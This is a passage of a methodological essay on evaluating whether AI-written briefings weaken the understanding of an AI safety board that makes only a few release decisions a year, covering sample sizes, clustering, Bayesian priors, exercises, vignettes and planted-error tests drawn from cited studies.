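$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

Ruth might therefore fail after as many as 53% of decisions. Bringing that upper limit below 10% would take 29 passes in a row, or more than seven years.

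A year without failures would be poor evidence that all is well, but failures are more informative. If Ruth's true failure rate were 5%, the chance of two or more failures in four decisions would be only about 1.4%, so two failures in a year would be good evidence that something is wrong.

Comparing two kinds of briefing takes more cases still. Suppose members find 80% of planted errors in staff briefings and 50% in AI briefings, which would be a very large difference. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for the number of independent cases each group needs. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

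$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5]}{(0.8 - 0.5)^2} \approx 36$$

A slightly more conservative version of the formula gives 39 cases per group. If each decision counts as one case, the board would take almost 20 years to make enough decisions for two groups.

### Forty statements are not forty cases

An evaluator could collect answers faster by scoring ten statements in each briefing, which would give 40 answers a year from each member, but answers about the same decision tend to be alike. If Omar doesn't understand how the filters work, he will probably miss several errors about them. If he reads one briefing late at night, he may do badly on all ten statements.

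The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity. It is 0 when answers about the same decision are no more alike than answers about different ones, and 1 when all the answers about a decision are right or wrong together. With $m$ statements per decision, the evaluator has to divide the number of answers by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$. At $\rho = 0.3$,

$$\frac{40}{1 + (10-1) \times 0.3} = \frac{40}{3.7} \approx 11$$

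If all 40 statements were planted errors and Omar found 30, a calculation that ignored the correlation would put his true rate between about 59% and 87%. With 11 independent cases and about the same success rate (8 out of 11), the range would be 39% to 94%.

Adding statements to each briefing hardly helps. A hundred per briefing would count as 13 independent cases instead of 11, and no number could raise the total above $4/0.3$, or about 13. Spreading the original 40 statements over 20 decisions would count as about 31 independent cases. If statements about the same decision were perfectly correlated, each decision would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for exam questions about the same passage.

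How bad this is depends on $\rho$. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, so 0.3 may be pessimistic. At 0.1, the 40 statements would count as about 21. But in tests of language models, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 among maths problems made from the same template, and only about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. The correlation among ten statements that all depend on one test report might be closer to that of the maths problems.

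The board can't reliably estimate $\rho$ from its own four decisions. Qiu tried a standard method that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related tasks. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects, and never when they came from one. Earlier results from ten other AI systems, however, predicted the spread of scores for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. An evaluator could likewise borrow a value of $\rho$ from a larger trial or from other boards, if their members and briefings are similar enough.

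### How much the starting assumption matters

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine a few observations with what the evaluator already believes. The evaluator expresses that belief as a prior, which says how plausible each possible failure rate is before the interviews. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use beta distributions for this. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior carries as much information as having already seen $a$ failures in $a + b$ cases. After $r$ failures in $n$ new cases, it becomes

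$$\text{Beta}(a + r,\ b + n - r)$$

Ruth passed all four interviews, so $r = 0$ and $n = 4$. Three evaluators with different priors would reach these conclusions:

| Prior | Expected failure rate before | Expected failure rate after | 95% upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), every rate equally plausible | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| Beta(1, 9), like 1 failure in 10 cases | 10% | 7% | 21% |
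| Beta(1, 99), like 1 failure in 100 cases | 1% | 1% | 3% |

All three evaluators saw the same interviews, but the highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest. The evaluator with the last prior learned almost nothing from the four real cases, because that prior has the weight of a hundred imaginary ones.

The Beta(1, 1) prior assumes a 50% chance that Ruth fails more than half the time, even though it looks neutral. Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to be neutral give very different results when there have been no failures. After ten cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit can range from almost zero to about 24%, depending on which of these priors the evaluator uses.

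Assuming the worst is not always cautious either. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians tested positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. Their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder at 5.3%. A pessimistic estimate of that rate put it at 1.8%, which made the illness look less likely. An evaluator who assumed the worst about members with staff briefings would make the same mistake, because a poor baseline makes the AI look harmless by comparison.

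The evaluator should therefore choose the prior before seeing any results and show how the conclusion changes with other reasonable priors. If a sceptic and an enthusiast still disagree after four decisions, the evaluator should report that.

### Borrowing from other boards

Other boards' results are a better basis for a prior than one evaluator's opinion. A hierarchical model estimates the average rate across boards and how much boards differ, then moves each board's result towards the average. Boards with few cases have their results moved the most.

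Suppose data from many companies suggest that boards find 60% of planted errors on average and vary about as much as a Beta(6, 4) distribution. For a board that found three out of four, the estimate is

$$\frac{6 + 3}{10 + 4} \approx 64\%$$

For a board that found 60 of 80 in independent cases, it would be 73%, much closer to the observed 75%. (A full hierarchical model also allows for uncertainty about the average and the variation.)

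Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) faced a similar shortage of data in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, with or without language models. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models and 5 of the 76 without them completed the core sequence of three tasks. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

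A hierarchical model that combined data from all five tasks and allowed for differences between people gave a ratio of 1.32 for the same sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate rose from below 1 to above 1 because people with language models had done better on four of the five tasks. The interval was narrower but still consistent with either harm or benefit. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial.

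Pooling also needs enough people or boards, not just enough observations. *The Convention Gap* (2026) tried to estimate how people's play with AI partners changed over repeated games, using 1,376 observations from only 10 participants. The hierarchical model failed its technical checks, so the paper draws no conclusion from it about learning. Pooling the seven members of one board has a similar weakness, because all seven worked on the same four decisions. Data from seven companies would help more, if the companies were willing to share them.

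### Comparing people with themselves

An evaluator can also reduce the number of people needed by testing each person with both kinds of briefing. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people in each of two separate groups, or 126 in all, according to Naqvi and colleagues' figures. If the same people work under both conditions and their two scores correlate at about 0.5, then 34 people are enough, which is still almost five boards of seven.

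Differences between the decisions can distort this comparison. If all seven members read an AI briefing in March and a staff briefing in June, low scores in March may only mean that March's decision was harder. To avoid this, the evaluator can randomly give four members the AI briefing and three the staff briefing in March, then swap the groups in June. Members have to answer the test questions before they meet, because they will learn from each other's briefings in the discussion.

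A single-case design studies one board, switching AI support on and off. For example, an evaluator could randomly pick two of the year's four decisions for AI briefings and use staff briefings for the other two. If scores fall whenever the board switches to AI briefings and recover whenever it switches back, coincidence becomes a less convincing explanation.

Four decisions are still too few to show that AI briefings lower scores. There are six ways to choose two decisions out of four, so even if the AI had no effect, the two with AI briefings would have the lowest scores one time in six. With eight decisions over two years, four of them with AI briefings, there are 70 ways to choose the four, and the chance falls to about 1.4%. With three boards each making four decisions in one year, the chance that the two with AI briefings would score lowest on all three boards is $(1/6)^3$, or about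 0.5%.

Switching works only for effects that end when the AI is removed. It is suitable for testing whether members notice errors in the briefing in front of them, but unsuitable for studying lost skills, which may take months to return, or new knowledge, which Ines would carry from a staff briefing in March to an AI briefing in June. Introducing AI to one board after another in random order works better for these slow changes.

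### Studying one decision closely

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews two ways organisations learn from rare events. They can simulate more of them or examine the few they have in much greater detail.

A detailed study of the safety board would begin before the vote. The evaluator would collect the file, the AI's drafts, members' questions to the AI, their private first judgements and a record of the meeting. For each premise the decision depends on, the evaluator would then trace who first raised it, who checked it against the file and whether it changed anyone's position. It helps to write down beforehand what copying and understanding would each look like. Members' reasons should follow the briefing, including its gaps, if they are copying it. If they understand the decision, some of them should raise considerations that the briefing omitted,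 or drop an argument once its premise fails.

Suppose the briefing never mentions withdrawal, Ines finds the problem in the annex, and the board changes its vote from full release to vetted customers. This one case shows that a member's understanding can still change a decision, and how it did so, but not how often that happens. A bad case can be just as useful. If all seven members approved a release because of the same false sentence, the board should fix how it checks briefings without waiting for a precise failure rate.

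But it is easy to slant a close study towards a comfortable story. March and colleagues note that organisations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation of events with getting it right. A board reviewing its own vote may settle on an account that embarrasses nobody. Two outsiders would be harder to influence if they wrote separate accounts before comparing them.

### Member, board or decision?

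The unit of analysis has to match the unit that the researchers randomised or sampled. Seven board members who each judge ten statements for each of four decisions produce 280 answers, but Naqvi and colleagues warn against treating these as 280 cases. If the evaluator randomly chose which decisions came with AI briefings for the whole board, there are four cases. If members received different briefings within each decision, the evaluator can compare members but still has to allow for the similarity of answers about the same decision. If companies were randomly assigned to AI or staff briefings, each board is one case.

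The interviews and marked briefings should produce a score for each board member, because understanding is individual. But the board makes the decision as a group, and its members' average score can be a poor predictor of what the board will notice.

Suppose two boards each receive a briefing with four planted errors, and every member of both boards finds two. On the first board, everyone finds the same two. On the second, members find different errors, and together they find all four. Both boards average 50%, but only the second could correct the whole briefing.

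A board may choose badly even when its members together know enough to choose well. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes a long line of experiments in which each member of a group holds different information, and the group can find the best option only by combining it. Members tend to talk about what everyone already knows. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, notes that a team may not give the right answer even when one member has it.

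Voting doesn't reliably make up for this, because members often make the same mistakes. In a cancer diagnosis task in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. A majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent.

Groups may also treat AI advice differently than individuals do. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, either alone or in groups that had to agree in a chatroom. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. Some groups used it as a tiebreaker when members disagreed. By contrast, in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw second opinions from their peers followed the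 AI less, again whether it was right or wrong, and the effect grew as more peers disagreed with the AI. The need to reach agreement might explain the difference, since a group can use the AI to settle an argument, while a person reading other opinions can take them as reasons to doubt the AI.

Discussion can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges followed a debate and then discussed the question together. After the discussion, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%.

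The evaluator therefore needs a separate score for the board. After each member has marked the briefing alone, the members can discuss it and produce a joint list of errors. If they found all four errors between them but the joint list contains only two, the discussion lost half of the errors they had found. Each decision gives only one board score, so after a year the evaluator should describe the four results individually rather than combine them into a percentage.

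## Can simulated decisions stand in for real ones?

A safety board that makes four real decisions a year could make twenty simulated ones in a day. Whoever writes a simulated case decides what is true in it, so the case can have a right answer to score decisions against. But members may not think about an invented release the same way they think about a real one.

### Exercises, old cases and vignettes

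In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario while a facilitator introduces new events, called injects. A wargame usually adds an opponent. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes HAIWIRE, an exercise in which players draw a random AI incident and respond to a series of random injects. It takes a small group at least twenty minutes. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, a three-hour game in which players with nuclear and cyber expertise act as members of a national security cabinet.

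Exercises can show how people, individually and in groups, revise a decision when the facts change, but they yield few decisions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) describes classroom simulations of crises such as a dispute over Greenland. In most of them, each group of students made six choices, three in each of two rounds. Every option had a severity rating. Even when no option is right, an evaluator could use these ratings to measure whether AI advice moves players towards harsher actions.

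A disguised historical case gives people the evidence that real decision-makers had, with new names and a new setting. In Carter Racing, a business school case that Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin wrote in the 1980s, a team whose engines have sometimes failed must decide whether to race on a cold day. The failure data come from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in the cold. Students see the temperatures on days when an engine failed, but the danger of cold becomes clear only if somebody asks for the temperatures on days when no engine failed.

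A single disaster doesn't prove that the decision behind it was bad, so outcomes are no better for grading simulated decisions than for grading a real board's. But investigators have often since established which premises were true. An evaluator can therefore score whether a board member found the false premise, even if experts still disagree about how the board should have voted.

Both the members and the AI may recognise an old case. If the AI has read about the disaster, its advice will be better than any adviser could have given at the time. The evaluator can ask the AI to name the real event and drop the case if it succeeds, or use a company's unpublished decisions instead.

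Vignettes are the quickest substitute for real decisions. In a matched set, the cases come in pairs of similar difficulty, so a member can have an AI briefing on one and a staff briefing on the other. Specialists settle the answers in advance, most easily by agreeing that one option is bad. Vignettes leave out the long file, the discussion and the change of facts halfway through.

The numbers of cases here are rough estimates for a six-hour day:

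| Substitute | What an evaluator can score | Cases in a day | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Votes, changes of mind, reasons, the group's discussion | 2 exercises with about 8 linked votes | Rules and facts that the designers write |
| Disguised historical case | Whether members find the premises that proved false | 4 to 6 | Later investigations |
| Matched vignettes | Votes, reliance, planted errors found | About 20 | Specialists' agreement |

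### An exercise for the safety board

A three-hour exercise could have four rounds. In each one, members have to decide who may use a new model. The company's written policy, which is part of the file, settles the right answer:

- Everyone may use the model if it scores below 35% on the cyberattack test and the company can withdraw it within 24 hours.
- Only vetted customers may use it if the score is below 35% but withdrawal takes longer.
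- The board must pause the release if the score is 35% or more.

At the start, the model scores 28% and the company can withdraw it in four hours. In round 2, a supplier writes that a change to its systems has raised the withdrawal time to three days. In its new briefing, the AI makes the planted error of claiming that the letter concerns only billing, and it still recommends release to everyone. In round 3, the model scores 31% on a retest with more time per task, and an alarmed engineer emails the whole board. In round 4, the company repairs the withdrawal system and tests it three times.

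Members vote privately in each round. They then hand in the briefing and write down one change in the facts that would alter their vote, and what the new vote would be. Two raters give each answer from 0 to 2 points, as in the unaided interview. The score sheet might look like this:

| Round | New information | AI recommends | Right answer | Paul | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 28%, withdrawal in 4 hours | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
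| 2 | Withdrawal takes 3 days | Everyone | Vetted | Everyone | Vetted | Vetted |
| 3 | Score 31% on a retest | Vetted | Vetted | Vetted | Vetted | Pause |
| 4 | Withdrawal in 6 hours | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Pause |
| Right votes | | 3 of 4 | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Points for reasons | | | | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Paul got more votes right than Omar by voting with the AI every time, but Omar noticed the withdrawal problem that Paul missed. Omar's mistake is to treat any rise in the score as a reason to pause, although the model is still below the policy's limit. The exercise doesn't reward blanket suspicion, because a member who voted for a pause in every round would get no votes right.

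After the private votes, the members discuss the case and vote as a board, which gives the separate board score. To compare the AI with staff, the evaluator can give some members a staff briefing that contains the same false claim about billing.

The facilitator has to begin each round from the same facts however the safety board has just voted, because otherwise a board that paused in round 1 would never reach round 2. But board members may lose interest if their votes change nothing. *Wargames as Data* points out a similar problem in the International Crisis War Game, which has no live opponent, so players' actions have muted consequences and players may become less engaged.

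The written policy makes scoring easy, but the four rounds then test whether members can apply a policy, not whether they could write or question one. The exercise could therefore end with a problem that the policy doesn't cover, such as a hospital that needs the model during a pause. For that problem, raters would score only the members' reasons.

### A merger with a known ending

*Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (Camuffo and colleagues, 2025) is a registered trial of AI advice on a real strategic decision. The revised plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' experiments, calls for at least 400 experienced managers from medical technology and biotechnology to judge an acquisition by the drug company Biogen that closed in November 2025. About 100 have web search, 120 also have ChatGPT, and 180 also have Aristotle, a system of several AI agents that researchers at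 Bocconi University in Milan built to help people reason about causes.

All the managers first watch a short video about building a causal theory of a strategy. Then they decide whether to buy, name the highest price they would pay, estimate the chances of success and write down their theory. The session takes about an hour.

The researchers will use the Brier score to grade the managers' probabilities against seven aims that the board set for the acquisition. They can't do this before the last quarter of 2028, so until then they will use how Biogen's share price moved when the company announced the deal. The plan scheduled the trial for April and May 2026, and no results appear to be public yet.

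Using a real outcome avoids a dispute about what counts as a good strategy, but all 400 managers are judging the same acquisition. Suppose managers with AI give it a 75% chance of success on average and managers without AI give it 65%. If everyone in each group gave the average answer, the Brier scores would be:

| | Acquisition succeeds | Acquisition fails |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
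| Without AI, 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Lower scores are better, so the AI group looks better if the acquisition succeeds and worse if it fails. Either way, the trial might only be showing that AI makes managers more optimistic. More managers wouldn't solve this. It would take more acquisitions, including some that failed. (Seven aims help a little, but they all belong to one deal and may succeed or fail together.)

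Another difficulty is that all three groups can search the web. Biogen announced the deal in September 2025, so a manager who recognised the case could look up how the market had reacted.

The original plan made the quality of managers' theories a main outcome, to be rated by experts who didn't know which managers had used AI. Under the revised plan, experts will still assess the written answers blind, but theory quality is no longer a listed outcome. The outcomes now include the size and complexity of each theory, which software will measure by turning the text into a causal diagram. A large diagram can still contain many false links, and some of its causes may come from the AI, since managers write their theories with the AI at hand. A test of understanding would require managers to explain their decision again without the AI.

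### More confidence than quality

*Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Strategy Science*, reports an earlier experiment with a simpler version of Aristotle. In December 2024, 976 managers recruited online each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They then revised their plans alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 5 before and after revision, without knowing which group it came from.

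Managers with GPT-4o improved their plans by 0.26 points more than managers who worked alone, while those with Aristotle showed no detectable extra improvement. Both groups became more confident in their plans than the managers without AI. Aristotle users raised their estimates of the chance of success by 3.3 percentage points more than managers without AI did, twice the extra rise among GPT-4o users. Aristotle users with a doctorate raised theirs by 8.4 points, but their plans showed no clear gain in quality. Nearly two-thirds of these users had asked Aristotle only one question.

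The paper reports a more promising result for managers with at least ten years' experience, whose plans improved by 0.42 points with Aristotle. Their confidence also rose by 0.39 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.23 for all Aristotle users, although the paper describes the improvement as "without confidence inflation". Some of the increase in confidence may have been justified, since their plans were better. There were only 184 such managers across the three groups, so the result needs repeating.

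The task had no right answer, so the study depended on its raters. Two newer language models also rated the plans, and their exact scores hardly agreed with the experts' (a kappa of about 0.10). The models' average ratings still correlated with the experts' at 0.74 before the revision, so both groups ranked the plans similarly but used the scale differently. An evaluator without ground truth can probably trust a ranking of plans more than their scores.

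As in the merger trial, nobody asked the managers to explain their plans without the AI.

### Most crisis games test the AI

National security has a long tradition of wargames, and researchers now run many with AI. Few of them examine what happens to the judgement of a person whom an AI advises. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, for evaluations of AI in foreign policy. They found 12 relevant papers. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, on subjects such as the risk that language models escalate a crisis. The other seven tested AI on strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. None of the 12 appears to test whether human leaders understand a decision better or worse after AI advice. (Governments may have classified studies that do.)

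Other crisis games follow the same pattern. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), one of the 12, 214 security experts and several language models played the same US-China crisis separately. The designers made sure no action was best, which suits a comparison of behaviour but leaves no correct answer to score decisions against. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), Jaffer and Jones had a human committee and GPT-4 handle the same Taiwan crisis in parallel. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports a game in which an AI played the opponent of NATO defence attachés, and states that it did not evaluate the humans' decisions.

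In a set of 2023 games, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI, so AI was part of the scenario rather than an adviser. In the nuclear crisis described in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), both nations had AI players. Solopova and colleagues compared six models with students. None of the six projects covered so far gave its human players an AI adviser.

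The nearest exception is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers negotiate, make promises and then reveal secretly written moves at the same time. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave 41 players an adviser based on Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy at a very high level. Each turn, every player randomly got suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, and the researchers measured how many points the player gained or lost in that turn.

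Players who got both kinds of advice gained the most. Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and veterans 6.4%. With advice, people who had never played before did about as well as veterans. Gu and colleagues add that players could benefit from advice they read but don't follow, so acceptance rates may understate an adviser's influence.

Randomly assigning advice by turn produces a lot of data from few games, here 1,070 player turns from twelve games. But a plan that a player learns from the AI in one turn can still guide the next, even if they get no advice then, which would make the advice look less useful than it is. And because nobody tested the novices afterwards, their points don't show whether they understood the strategy. An evaluator could stop such a game halfway, take the AI away and ask each player what their neighbour would have to do to make them change their plan.

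*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closer to the comparison a board needs. Participants play a city manager, make a forecast, receive advice from an AI or a human expert, and forecast again. This study and the naval game Parakh and Feigh used to study delayed feedback show that a simulated decision can include an adviser without much trouble. So crisis games with advised leaders seem to be lacking because researchers have chosen to ask other questions.

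### When the substitute is a different task

Even a well-run simulation can mislead if it asks people to do something they would not do in the real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warned of this early in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). They showed people 24 photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether each meal contained more than a certain share of fat. Its explanations were either photographs of similar meals or lists of the ingredients it had recognised.

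In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation, a common task in such studies. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals | Ingredients |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
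| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

In the prediction task, accuracy did not differ between explanations that showed photographs of similar meals and explanations that listed ingredients. When people made the decision themselves, the photographs helped them resist wrong advice much more than the list did. Those people trusted the list more and found it more helpful, so their self-reports were also a poor guide to which explanation helped them resist wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

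They suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can ignore it. This is supported by a smaller study in which 11 people had to think aloud while they judged the meals. Most preferred the similar photographs, as people doing the prediction task had. An evaluator who asks board members to talk through their reasoning during an exercise may therefore make them more careful than they normally are.

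The participants were online workers paid a few dollars to judge photographs, and even the "actual" task was a simulation with nothing at stake. The experiments therefore show that a task other than making the decision can fail to predict the decision, but not that simulated decisions fail to predict real ones. This warning applies more to a test in which members mark errors in a briefing than to a vignette in which they vote, because marking errors forces them to inspect every sentence, which nothing in a real meeting does.

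### How pilots and nuclear operators practise

Some professions can't wait for real cases to test people's decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires licensed operators of nuclear power plants to take an operating test every year, and crews do part of it in a simulator of their control room. The simulator can stage a loss of cooling, which most operators will never see in their careers. Operators who fail must retrain before they return to the controls.

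A board exercise can easily reproduce some of the realism of a plant simulator by using the board's usual room, its usual AI and a file of the usual length. But a plant simulator runs on equations that engineers can check against measurements, while the designer of a board exercise has to guess, for example, that the attackers give up after two days.

Simulators can also show which skills have faded. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

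Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these thinking tasks. This was only a correlation in a small group, with no measurements from before the pilots had used automation. If boards are similar, members who use AI may keep visible skills, such as asking fluent questions in meetings, but lose track of how the premises fit together. In that case, an exercise should focus on changes like the supplier's letter, where members have to work out the consequences themselves.

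### Would they do the same for real?

If a board in an exercise releases an invented model, nobody suffers, so people may make less effort than they would in a real meeting and follow the AI more readily. In experiments, incentives do affect how much people rely on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested different incentive schemes with 180 participants and found that the schemes significantly reduced overreliance. Shaw and Nave's participants also overrode more wrong advice when they received money and feedback.

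But people who know they are being tested may also try harder than usual. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that participants took longer to judge tutors' replies to pupils with AI than without it. It suggests that the experiment itself may have encouraged them to be accurate, and raises the possibility that busy teachers would just follow the AI and skip its explanations. Low stakes and observation may therefore have opposite effects on effort, and there seems to be no good evidence on which effect is stronger for a board.

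Political pressure is harder to simulate. A real member may know that the chief executive has promised investors the release by June, and that the last person to object lost their seat. An evaluator can ask a colleague to play an angry investor, but that colleague can't end anyone's career. Votes in an exercise are therefore a poor guide to how members would vote under real pressure.

An exercise can be useful even if the decisions made in it are poor predictors of real ones. Strategic understanding is an ability, and fear of the chief executive changes how Ines votes more than what she can explain. If she can explain in an exercise that slow withdrawal rules out a full release, she can probably do so for a real file of similar difficulty. Exercises are less useful for measuring attention, because a member who reads every annex in an exercise may read none the night before a real vote.

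The difference in scores between people given AI briefings and people given staff briefings may also apply to real decisions better than the scores themselves. If low stakes reduce everyone's effort equally, that difference should change little. But busy people may skim AI briefings more than staff briefings, in which case an exercise with plenty of time would understate the difference. The evaluator can check for this by giving some groups a realistic deadline and other work to do.

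Researchers can also study realism directly. *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making*, another Bocconi trial, varied both the kind of AI support and how plausible the decision problem was. If plausibility changes the AI's effect, evaluators will have to be more careful with far-fetched scenarios.

The most direct way to test transfer would be to question board members in the same way after exercises and after real decisions, and see whether the same people do well in both. One board is too small for this, because with seven members even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9.

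Companies could also share files from real decisions. After one company's board has decided, an evaluator could disguise the file and give it to another company's board as an exercise, with the same AI briefing and questions. A single pair of boards might differ for many reasons, but if boards across a dozen pairs found the same false premises whether or not the decision was real, the objection about stakes would be much weaker.

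## Which measures can a body that decides rarely use?

The safety board makes four real decisions a year, plus as many simulated ones as its members will sit through. Some of the five measures work on the real decisions, while others belong in exercises. The times below are rough estimates:

| Measure | Does it need a right answer? | Cases needed | Use on a real decision? | Time per member | Easiest way to cheat |
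|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions under wrong advice | Yes, or an option that specialists agree is bad | Dozens | No | 18 minutes per vignette | Reject every recommendation |
| Planted errors | Yes, a file that shows what is wrong | Dozens of errors in several briefings | Only with errors nobody planted | 45 minutes per briefing | Mark nearly everything |
| Unaided explanation and defence | No, but it needs an answer key of premises | One is already useful | Yes | 30 minutes per decision | Rehearse likely answers |
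| Calibration of reliance | Yes for the ratios, no for recording first judgements | Dozens for the ratios | First judgements only | 15 minutes per decision | Guess the AI's view and record it as one's own |
| Change in understanding | Depends on which test the evaluator repeats | Two or more tests per member and a comparison group | No, test between decisions | 1 hour per test | Do badly on the first test |

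A board could ask members to defend every real decision without the AI's help and record their first judgements, use wrong advice and planted errors only in exercises, and test members before it adopts the AI so that it can measure later changes. This plan is mostly right but needs a few changes.

### Real decisions or exercises

Unaided defence is the best measure for real decisions because a single case can give the board a reason to act. Suppose the board postpones its vote whenever four or more of its seven members can't name a premise that would change it. If each member has a 90% chance of naming one, and their chances are independent, the rule raises a false alarm about 0.3% of the time. If a poor briefing lowers each member's chance to 40%, the rule catches the problem 71% of the time. Members who read the same briefing will tend to fail together, so false alarms will be more common.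 But when four members fail together, the briefing may well be the cause, and the board can ask for a better one before it votes.

Members who expect an interview may also think harder, which would help the board decide well but make it more difficult for a researcher to observe ordinary meetings.

Recording members' judgements before they read the AI's briefing takes less effort but shows less. Suppose four of seven members favour a pause beforehand, and all seven vote for release afterwards. The briefing changed at least four members' minds, but the record can't show whether it should have. The chair can ask them for their reasons, which may be good. Members also read a neutral summary before recording their first judgements, and staff should write it without AI so that AI doesn't influence those judgements.

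Some real decisions are too urgent for this. If the company has two hours to withdraw a model, each member can write one sentence before opening the AI's advice, and the evaluator can hold the interviews the next day. These interviews still measure understanding, but they come too late to improve the vote.

An evaluator should not give the board deliberately wrong advice on a real decision. The advice could cause the harm the board exists to prevent, and the evaluator couldn't score most of the results without a known right answer.

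A body can, however, partly test error detection in its real meetings, provided nobody plants errors. Each member independently marks suspected mistakes in the briefing, specialists check the briefing against the file, and staff correct every mistake before the vote. One briefing may contain too few mistakes to measure anyone's ability, but each correction improves a decision that matters.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on asking members whether they have checked the briefing and feel comfortable with it, although asking would be much quicker. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were not obvious. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect.

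The remaining measure, change over time, does need a test before the board adopts AI. A board that already uses AI can't find out what its members have lost, but it can measure further changes and test new members before their first AI briefing. Members might do badly on the first test on purpose so that they seem to improve later. If the comparison group has the same reason to do so, the distortion should be about equal in both groups, and comparing their changes will largely remove it.

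### Planting errors in a live briefing

Airports plant false threats in live work, so perhaps boards could too. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software was set to plant a false threat in 2.9% of the X-rays, and the screeners knew about the monitoring but not which bags would appear to contain a false threat. When they found one, they learned at once that it was false and had to inspect the bag again without it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that airport screeners also get a message when they miss a planted threat.

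The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted threats were more likely to find these real items. This is the best argument for planting errors in live work, because it shows that the scores can say something about real threats. (An earlier study by other researchers found a correlation in one set of data but not in another.)

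However, it took about 100 planted threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when scores have consequences for a person. A standard formula gives the factor by which a test must grow to raise its reliability from 0.7 to 0.8:

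$$k = \frac{0.8 \times (1 - 0.7)}{0.7 \times (1 - 0.8)} \approx 1.7$$

That would take about 170 planted threats, and a reliability of 0.9 would take about 390. With one planted error per real decision, the safety board would need 25 years to reach the first 100, and it would put those decisions at risk for almost no measurement.

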